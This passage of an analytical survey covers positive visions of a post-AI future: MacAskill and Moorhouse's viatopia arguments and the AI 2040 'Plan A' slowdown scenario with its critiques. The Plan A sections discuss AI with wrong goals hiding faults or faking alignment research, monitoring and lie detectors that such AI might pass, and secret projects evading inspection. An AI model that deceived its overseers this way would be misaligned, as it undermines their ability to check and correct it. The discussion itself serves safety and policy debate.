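This emergency brake is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down the AI industry by refusing to sign. Buterin accepts central control here partly because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster, and laws usually exempt them. His design would make it impossible to keep one country's chips running while the others were shut off. A government could still secretly make chips without the lock for its own army, and inspectors would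 have to find them.

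## Viatopia and the claim that avoiding disaster is not enough

Air filters and limits on computing power might keep people alive and in control of AI. The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would still miss most of the possible good. In their *Better Futures* essays, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, they compare making catastrophe less likely with making the future better if no catastrophe happens, and conclude that both deserve roughly equal priority. In January 2026, MacAskill proposed aiming for viatopia.

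### Surviving and flourishing

The series starts with a simple model in which the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *S* is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, AI takeover and any other catastrophe that destroys nearly all value. *F* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids them, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1.

If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Certain survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Full flourishing, in which every future that people survive into is as good as it could be, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

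These inputs are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. The first two rows below use his numbers, and the others show what different beliefs would imply.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
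| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The gain from flourishing is *S*(1 − *F*) and the gain from survival is (1 − *S*)*F*. The difference is *S* − *F*, so flourishing offers more room for improvement whenever *F* is lower than *S*. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky does, can agree that most surviving futures would be mediocre and still care more about survival. Someone who thinks a pleasant, free and peaceful world would be nearly as good as any world could be can also care more about survival.

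In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put *F* below 1%. Some of the arguments in these essays then brought his estimate closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. With *S* at 0.8, raising *F* from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio from about 400 to 36.

The model also compares two complete successes, neither of which anyone can achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, because people may have much less idea how to improve *F* than how to prevent a pandemic. Part of his reply is that flourishing gets less attention, since nearly everyone already has a selfish reason to avoid catastrophe. He also argues that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly coordinated. The futures saved by preventing a catastrophe would then tend to be worse than average, which makes saving them less valuable than the model implies.

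### Why a near-best future is a narrow target

The low value of *F* depends on the claim that few surviving futures come close to the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island.

They list questions with no safe default that a future society will have to answer. If people own digital minds as they own software today, enormous numbers of those minds might live much worse lives than they could have. But if digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important.

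Theories of well-being raise a similar problem. Today, someone who values only pleasure and someone who also values knowledge and friendship agree about most ways of helping people, because almost everyone benefits from health and money. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the two views. It might fill the galaxy with machines that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, or with people who lead varied and difficult lives. Each side could see the other's ideal future as an almost complete waste.

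How much a mistake matters depends on how the answers combine. Suppose there are five such questions, each with an even chance of a good answer. If each good answer adds a fifth of the possible value, the future achieves half of that value on average. If the answers multiply, one bad answer reduces the value to zero, so all five must be good. The chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a smoother version, in which each answer gets a random score between 0 and 1 and the future's value is the product of the five scores. The average value is again about 3%, and half of all futures score below 1%. Even a future at the 99.9th percentile scores only 48%. The average is about 6.5% of that score, which happens to fall within MacAskill's range for *F*.

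Multiplication describes some losses reasonably well. Severe chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well, and a world of happy, free clones might also lack something important. But the model's result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. The 3% would become one in a million with 20 questions instead of five, or 59% with five questions and a 90% chance of answering each one well.

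The model also treats the five answers as independent. If a single trait, such as a society's willingness to listen to criticism, decided all five, a 50% chance of having that trait would give an average of 50% even when the scores are multiplied. And the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no score can fall below zero.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument doesn't depend on this model. They ask which moral views are "easygoing", meaning that many different futures would count as mostly great, and which are "fussy".

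Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy, in that a very good future can still fall far short of the best one. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Achieving most of that value would also require using the resources in the right way, because a few uses might be far more valuable than all the rest, just as a few books account for most sales. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. If other kinds of mind could feel something much stronger, a universe full of pleasant lives would miss most of the possible value.

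These views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people reject that conclusion. An obvious way to avoid it is to put a ceiling on value, so that once the future is good enough, more of the same adds little.

Even on a view with a ceiling on how good a future can be, a tiny proportion of bad things can make that future much worse. Suppose that a happy civilisation around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, and that one star's worth of misery is as bad as that civilisation is good. Suppose also that a civilisation spread over 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something terrible. The good part takes it almost to the ceiling, but the bad part amounts to one star's worth of misery and cancels half the total. One part in 10²² of the world's $400 trillion of wealth today is four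 millionths of a cent.

One could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This gives an easygoing view, but it has an odd implication. It implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them, would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single happy solar system would make it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this and some related problems make easygoing views unlikely.

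The trouble with this argument is that all the views it covers, including those presented as more plausible, have consequences that most people would reject. A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody has yet found the right theory. Until someone does, the ordinary belief that a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible may be at least as trustworthy as the theories that contradict it.

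### Whether moral views would converge

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People might similarly work out what the best future is and then build it. A surprising number of readers of the essay drafts believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing this.

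MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's current agreement about what is good will last. They think people agree about health and wealth mainly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and expect the agreement to end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done little moral thinking so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people walking in slightly different directions get farther apart the longer they walk.

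The abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights suggest that moral views improve over time, but enslaved people and women could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens can't, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, and people who never come into existence can't object. Some past moral agreement also came from pressure. In 1890 the Mormon Church gave up polygamy under pressure from the US government, after the church's president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

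Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not want advice about their basic values. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their existing goals. Even if you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

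MacAskill and Moorhouse find little sign so far that great wealth makes people more generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people with different starting values and ways of thinking about them have no particular reason to end up agreeing. Each half involves some guesswork. People do sometimes act on unwelcome moral conclusions, as some slaveholders did when they freed their slaves. Humans also share much of their psychology, which could bring them fairly close to agreement even without objective moral truths. But if the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, getting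 fairly close is not enough.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which acts only where people's considered wishes agree, might therefore leave most of the universe's resources without an agreed use.

### Trade between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future is most likely to come about through trade. Only some people would then need to aim for it, as long as they could bargain with everyone else.

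Suppose people with the best moral view own a tenth of the galaxies and everyone else cares mostly about life near Earth. Without trade, the future achieves about a tenth of its potential. But the others have little use for distant galaxies, so they might trade nearly all of them for something they want at home.

Trade is harder if both sides want the same galaxies. Suppose one group values only pleasure, another values only achievement, and each owns half the galaxies. If each uses its own half as it likes, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they could instead fill all the galaxies with lives that were 80% as good as the ideal by both standards, each would get 80%. But the argument about fussy views suggests that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. A mixed life might then score only 5% by both standards, and neither group would agree to it. So the belief that makes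 the target narrow also makes this kind of compromise less useful.

Trade can also fail to happen at all. A dictator with all the power has no need to bargain. If galaxies go to whoever reaches them first, the people who would use them best may have nothing to trade. And if nobody holds the right moral view, nobody will trade for the right future.

A ruthless group could also threaten to create suffering unless those who care most about preventing it hand over their resources. On the view that one part in 10²² of misery can halve the value of the future, carrying out even a few such threats would be ruinous. A market in galaxies would therefore need rules against blackmail and someone strong enough to enforce them.

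### Why early choices might last

Past attempts to settle the future have mostly failed, because rulers died, rivals invaded or new inventions upset the old order. MacAskill thinks AI could soon change this by giving some people much greater control over what comes after them and by making such disruption rarer. If he is right, the case for leaving these questions to later and wiser generations is weaker.

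Dictators currently have to replace their officials, and the replacements may have other ideas. AI officials could apply the same rules for as long as their computers ran. People could also choose the preferences of their descendants, including digital ones, so that the next generation would not want to rebel. A civilisation that had already invented most of what is possible would face fewer surprises. And if defending a star system is easier than attacking it, the first settlers might never lose their territory.

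A regime wouldn't need all of these powers at once. It might only have to survive for ten years to acquire technology that would secure it for another fifty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The argument can't be tested against past cases, but it doesn't require certainty. Even a modest chance that decisions about AI or space will be permanent is a good reason to take unusual care over them. It is a weaker reason to try to write a perfect constitution now, because early mistakes would last too, including those of people who meant well.

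### What viatopia is

In Forethought's essay on viatopia, MacAskill defines it as a halfway stage from which society is likely to go on to a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The name means roughly "by way of this place". He doesn't recommend any particular utopia. He compares viatopia to a teenager getting a good education without knowing what career to choose, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around.

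Under a more exact definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, today's world has an expected value of 0.08, and a viatopia would have at least 0.5, more than six times as much. A permanent common-sense utopia might fall below that threshold, however happy its people were. A poorer society might qualify if it had a good chance of improving.

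The exact version also allows a surprisingly high risk of extinction. A society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would score 0.55 and count as a viatopia. MacAskill offers a different definition for people who don't think value can be measured this way. It requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This definition is closer to what most people would want from a safe place to stop and think.

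To describe such a society, he borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list of equivalents for a whole society includes:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
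- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. A wide range of futures should remain open, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn.

Some of these aims conflict. Scientific knowledge can help terrorists make a virus, and stability can also protect bad rules. The list doesn't rank the aims, so two governments could accept it and still disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. That choice is one of MacAskill's own examples of a decision that needs a larger goal.

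### Piecemeal reform and utopia

Popper thought that reformers should fix visible problems one at a time. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, has a similar idea, which he has called "protopia" since 2011. In *Protopia*, Kelly (2026) describes a good future as one that consists of small improvements. He thinks a world without serious problems is impossible, because every benefit brings new problems and these drive progress. He also thinks such a world would soon be boring, and that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison".

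MacAskill shares much of this distrust of utopias. But in Forethought's essay, he also objects to solving one problem at a time, which he compares to climbing by always taking the next step up. The climber may end up on top of a small hill, across the valley from a mountain. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way if each decision that officials handed to AI improved public services, but together those decisions left voters without influence.

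Popper would probably answer that reformers know whether the next change is an improvement but can only guess what the best society would be, so a leader who makes life worse now for the sake of a distant ideal may be wrong. Viatopia is less vulnerable to this objection than a full utopia, because it mostly asks for a better understanding of where to go and a lower risk of disaster. A piecemeal reformer would want many of the same things.

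The two approaches differ most over benefits that would be hard to take back. Suppose a government could end poverty by selling permanent rights to other star systems. A piecemeal reformer would see this as a solution to an urgent problem with few obvious drawbacks. Someone aiming for viatopia would rather lease the rights for a limited period, even if that raised less money.

Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic who directs research on the future of intelligence, is more willing than MacAskill to use the word "utopia". In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Cave (2026) proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Like MacAskill, he thinks that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, and he wants AI to help establish the conditions for people to flourish. They differ partly in emphasis. MacAskill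 treats the failure of past utopias as a reason to aim for a halfway point, while Cave thinks people still need visions of utopia, as long as they hold them with humility. Cave's approach may inspire more people, since few would campaign for an intermediate state with high expected value.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then debate what the best society would be before doing anything permanent. MacAskill now treats this as only one possible form of viatopia. The reflection need not be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years.

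A long reflection might not lead humanity to a single answer. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that reflection can drive people apart, the process could end with clearer disagreements than it began with. It would still be useful if people then knew what they wanted and could trade with one another.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a deeper problem. To become safe enough to reflect, humanity would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about global government, space, human enhancement and the use of AI, which are the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over, and it is unclear what kind of institution people could trust to do that.

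Robin Hanson has made the best-known case against the idea of a long reflection. He argues that ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would, in his view, take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He adds that people would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

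This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change, but a weaker one to postponing a few decisions. Governments could, for instance, forbid permanent claims to other stars for 50 years and let people live, trade and invent as they liked in the meantime. Governments would still need inspectors and penalties, though on a much smaller scale. But people who expected to win the race to the stars would have little reason to wait.

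### Who would choose and who would enforce it

A commenter on the viatopia essay objects to its use of the word "we". The commenter says that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that even the more enlightened can't agree on anything significant. In the commenter's view, hoping for a consensus is itself utopian.

MacAskill can reply that viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia does. A Christian and a utilitarian who want opposite things from the distant future can both want to avoid a war and keep their chance to persuade others. But the objection is partly about power. A company or government that expects to control superintelligence doesn't need a consensus, and it would have to give up some of its own options to keep other people's open, so viatopia is less attractive to it than to groups that fear losing out.

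Keeping options open also requires rules that are hard to change, like those in a constitution. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that advanced AI may bring such rules closer to being locked in. For example, if AI systems enforced the constitution perfectly, nobody could get around a bad clause by quietly ignoring it.

One answer is to make commitments that MacAskill calls "explicitly temporary". For example, a treaty on space could lapse after 20 years unless its members renewed it. This reduces the danger of a permanent mistake, but the most powerful country could wait for the treaty to expire. The survey's author argues that if people have to make something permanent, it should be the framework that leaves the most choices open. Moving too slowly would lose time, but spreading the wrong values across the universe might be impossible to undo.

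That comparison leaves out some of the harms of waiting. People will die of diseases that a faster transition might have cured. Delay could also reduce human influence over the result if AI systems take over more of the economy and government in the meantime. Keeping options open is most valuable when the people who will eventually choose are likely to be wiser than people today and to still be able to act.

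### Doubts about the scale

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reply defending the essays says that the claim that most surviving futures achieve less than a tenth of what is possible doesn't mean they would be miserable. Even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be wonderful by present standards, and would score low because the best future would be so much better.

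This clears up the misunderstanding but leaves open whether such scores mean much. The scale assumes that one can compare any two futures, or any gambles between them. On some moral views, this isn't possible. A person may think that a small traditional society and a galaxy of digital minds are both good without being able to say how many times better one is than the other.

Uncertainty between moral views makes the numbers even less stable. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which someone finds three views equally likely. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.53. If survival always led to common-sense utopia, *F* would be 0.53, and full flourishing would be worth only 3.5 times as much as certain survival.

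But taking a simple average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Someone who thinks value has no ceiling would say that much more is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options to show how much this can matter:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
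| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The simple average strongly favours the cautious option and makes the ambitious one far worse than certain extinction. Another method, which compares the views in pairs, makes the ambitious option much more attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which method is right, and MacAskill worries that abstract arguments of this kind could lead him astray.

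So the ratio of 36 is a poor basis for dividing a budget between preventing pandemics and planning for space. Much of the practical advice in the series doesn't depend on it. MacAskill proposes preventing dictatorship, slowing the intelligence explosion, agreeing on rules for space and deciding what rights AI systems should have. The first two would also make catastrophe less likely, so people could support them whatever they think about distant galaxies. It is less clear that anyone today can make lasting improvements to the rules for space or digital minds. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, its author describes the work as exploratory and says its tractability is "still unclear".

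## AI 2040: Plan A, a negotiated slowdown

Few positive visions include a plan for achieving them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, spent a year developing one and published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They think the plan is plausible enough to aim for, though they don't expect governments to adopt it.

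### A policy tested by writing it out

Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, discussed its method, "scenario scrutiny", in an interview with Lawfare. Someone who favours a policy writes out a future in which governments try it, year by year, and looks for ways it could fail. A scenario about making a deal with China has to describe what happens when one side cheats, which the bare proposal leaves out. Writing the scenario also exposes a problem with a slowdown: it gives the world time to build far more AI chips, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart at a much faster pace. Plan A therefore had to include a way of destroying the new chips.

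But a story follows only one path, and its writer decides what every regulator concludes. So the method is better for finding gaps in a plan than for showing that the plan would work.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its premise in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they normally would, including trying to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The writers therefore have to make China's agreement believable, but not America's. The scenario tests whether the plan could work if the US government wanted it, and leaves open how likely that is.

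Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, calls this "selective optimism" and says it makes it hard to tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that many readers had the same trouble. Larsen has pointed them to a supplement that distinguishes the hopes from the forecasts.

### The choice in 2029

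Little changes in the scenario before the American election of 2028. AI agents do more of the work, but people still have to manage them. By the election, AI companies are so rich and the effects on jobs so visible that AI has become the main issue. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he expects events to move a bit faster than this. The new president has five options:

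- **Plan D**, for "do nothing" or "default": companies race to automate AI research, and the government puts AI in charge of more and more, for fear that China will do it first.
- **Plan C**, "burn the lead": the government adds safety rules, but only as many as it can without losing the lead to China, which allows a delay of a few months.
- **Plan B**: the same, with sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time.
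- **Plan S**, "shut it all down": AI development stops indefinitely.
- **Plan A**: the two countries make a deal to slow down and to check on each other.

Amodei's proposals of autumn 2026 are close to Plan C, although he also wants to seek an understanding with China. AI 2040 also includes short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. In all three, negotiations between the United States and China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

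Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short. Researchers can't simply fix each fault as it appears, because a capable AI with the wrong goals may hide its faults. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model from scratch. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. He also fears a war between the great powers, and a world in which one to three companies have taken over most jobs and privately choose their AIs' values.

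The main events after the president chooses Plan A are as follows.

| Year | Events in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029–30 | The United States and China declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models |
| 2031 | The two governments argue over a Chinese research breakthrough and agree to ban it |
| 2032 | Limits on robots and chips take effect |
| 2033 | The American economy is growing by more than 80% a year |
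| About 2035 | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the countries stop there |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2037–38 | Lie detectors for AI become reliable, and alignment becomes an established science |
| 2040 | People hand ultimate control to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

### Finding the chips

Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other has declared all its chips and is using them only as it says.

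New chips are easy to track, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors in the factories would make sure the chips went to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records would lead to many of the others. Alexander reports that the authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.

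The two countries then move the chips to licensed sites where each can station inspectors and install monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Forecasters measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million of these at the start of 2029, about 8% of them in China. If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's share, China could hide about 240,000. In one branch, a secret project has 500,000, which is only 0.5% of the computing power that went into AI research before the deal.

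"AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, a project with a two-hundredth of the computing power would be about 40 times slower. In a fuller calculation, which allows for ideas leaking from the legal projects, an illegal project would take somewhat more than a decade.

"AI 2040: Plan A" gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A commenter quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might gain even from a failed secret project, because the agreement would meanwhile have slowed the United States. This is a fair point about motives, but the agreement would also slow China's legal projects, and China would lose the deal if anyone found the secret one.

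### Open research and a rising limit

When training resumes, today's AI companies are still in business. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. But companies have to publish how they build and train their most advanced models, including their alignment techniques, while customers' conversations stay private. *AI 2040: Plan A* calls this "total research transparency". The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the basic idea as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

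Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single project had an overwhelming lead, and would let outsiders see what values a company was giving its AI. But Plan A would bar companies from publishing the weights of their best models, as Aguirre would.

The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. AI 2040 proposes that most of the progress under this limit come from more chips, and little from better algorithms. A larger model can reason in readable text, while a smaller one with better algorithms may have to reason in numbers that nobody can follow. A secret project could also copy a better algorithm but not a hundred million chips.

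In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. The technique would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine the safety checks, which depend on studying a model before release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two leaders bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

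### A dividend for people without work

AI-run industry brings a new danger, that one country could outgrow another and then crush it. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The countries in the deal therefore confine this industry to special zones that the others can inspect, and limit how many robots and chips each may have.

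The American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review that quotes the scenario at length. Demand from companies pushes the price of a permit for one robot to about $200,000. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the government auctions permits and uses the money to pay everyone a "citizen's dividend". Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans, which is close to the review's figure of $45,000 for the 2032 dividend.

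Alexander gives different figures, $25,000 a year when the payments begin in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The government pegs the dividend to the production of computing power, and the amounts are adjusted for an extreme fall in prices. They can't be ordinary dollars, because paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million people would take about $540 trillion a year, roughly 18 times what the American economy produces today. Even at 85% growth, output would take nearly five years to rise that much. The larger figure mostly reflects a guess about how far prices will fall.

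"AI 2040: Plan A" projects that world output will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. It expects the American economy to grow by a little over 80% a year, while the reviewer expects 30% to 60%. Over seven years, an economy would become 61 times larger at 80% growth and 13 times larger at 45%, the midpoint of the reviewer's range. Either would be enough to pay for a generous dividend, so the plan doesn't depend on the higher growth rate.

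In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and robots have built good new housing for anyone who wants it. Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be more than met, but he thinks old political parties and ideologies may disappear and that living through the change would be "bewildering and scary".

He knows that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". He answers that many companies in many countries would offer similar AI, and that the public could see what values each company had trained into it. This would make it harder for a company to swing an election through biased chatbots. It would do less to restrain the government, which would pay most people's income, as in the hypothetical country with ten million citizens.

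### The pause and the handover

Around 2035 the two countries stop raising the limit. AI now matches top human experts at almost everything, at lower cost and much higher speed. AI 2040 estimates that on the default course, only about two months would separate AI at this level from superintelligence. It argues for stopping here because people could still contain and monitor such systems even if some had bad intentions, but couldn't do the same with a superintelligence.

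Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably need more than ten years, but that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might need only a few. An AI with the wrong goals, however, might fake its research. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes beginning with limited trust, using the work people can check to make the AIs more honest, and giving them harder problems as confidence grows. It also relies on lie detectors for AI. The reviewer thinks there is about a 70% chance that these will be reliable in time, but worries that an AI could pass the test if it wrongly believes it shares people's goals.

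One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement finds it hard to believe that people would still have any choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AIs for ten years. An author replies that if containment doesn't work for AIs at the level of top experts, the countries should stop at a lower level. That is sensible, but the countries would have to discover the failure while they could still act on it.

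Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse an order to use them in a coup. Alexander favors the handover because people are the ones who break treaties, run secret projects and start nuclear wars, so these dangers remain as long as people have the final say.

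The handover is deliberately irreversible. Every earlier step in the plan can be undone somehow, but nobody could undo this one if the AIs had only seemed aligned. The date is flexible. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander writes that if the AIs want until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time.

In an epilogue, the superintelligences help people divide up the galaxies, under rules that include bans on slavery and torture. A commenter points out that an AI able to define torture for every kind of mind could probably answer most other moral questions, and asks how it became so good at philosophy. A co-author agrees that AI may not become good at philosophy by default and wishes they had thought about it more carefully.

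### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 designs the deal so that, if it breaks down, the world returns roughly to where it was before. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's new chips also need regular "continue" messages from the other. If the deal ends, both sides lose their new computing power and keep only the equivalent of what they had before, which has been in storage. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The hope is that destroying machines in a third country would be much less likely to start a world war than bombing a rival's territory.

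Tom Davidson, who had raised the problem with the authors when he read a draft, doubts that this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the authors' own rule that ten times the computing power means five times the speed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 speeds up like this:

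| Year in which the deal collapses | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The stock of algorithms that companies have published but are not allowed to use also grows, and a cheater could start using them all at once. More companies and countries would have the means to try this.

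The other side would therefore have to notice the cheating within hours, then destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy out the new AI. It would also have to be willing to attack. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each country from attacking, but here the same fear would stop the victim from enforcing the agreement.

By Davidson's account of the scenario, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. If the United States cheated and China carried out its threat, both sides would lose their new chips and the shares would return to 80% and 8%. China would be further behind, with a tenth as much computing power as the United States instead of more than half. It would also have to destroy factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the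 physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

He suggests that people might program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control over an act of war years before "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends trusting it with such decisions.

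Davidson would rather stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. The better algorithms might produce AI whose reasoning nobody can read, and they could leak to secret projects. But he argues that this approach keeps more options open, because a government can add chips later if it needs them, while it would struggle to get rid of data centres the economy had come to depend on. He says he isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the authors aren't either. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable.

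The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the speed of an intelligence explosion matters less than what people know about alignment when it begins, and they would know more in 2037 than in 2030. The delay helps if the deal lasts long enough for the research to succeed. The strength of the objection also depends on how dangerous AI development would be without the deal. A faster explosion makes little difference to someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99%, but for someone who puts it at 10%, partly because a chip shortage might prevent an explosion altogether, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Each year there is also more to destroy, so the threat of destruction becomes less believable even as it becomes more necessary.

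### Why not stop altogether

"AI 2040" takes Plan S seriously, and one of its authors wrote in reply to a comment that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they doubt that a halt would last. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt ended after ten years without progress on alignment, the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate.

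Secret projects would also continue during a halt, while legal ones would stop extending their lead. As chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous AI might eventually take no more hardware than a university has, and inspectors couldn't find every machine of that size. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For these reasons, he thinks a delay could last decades but not centuries.

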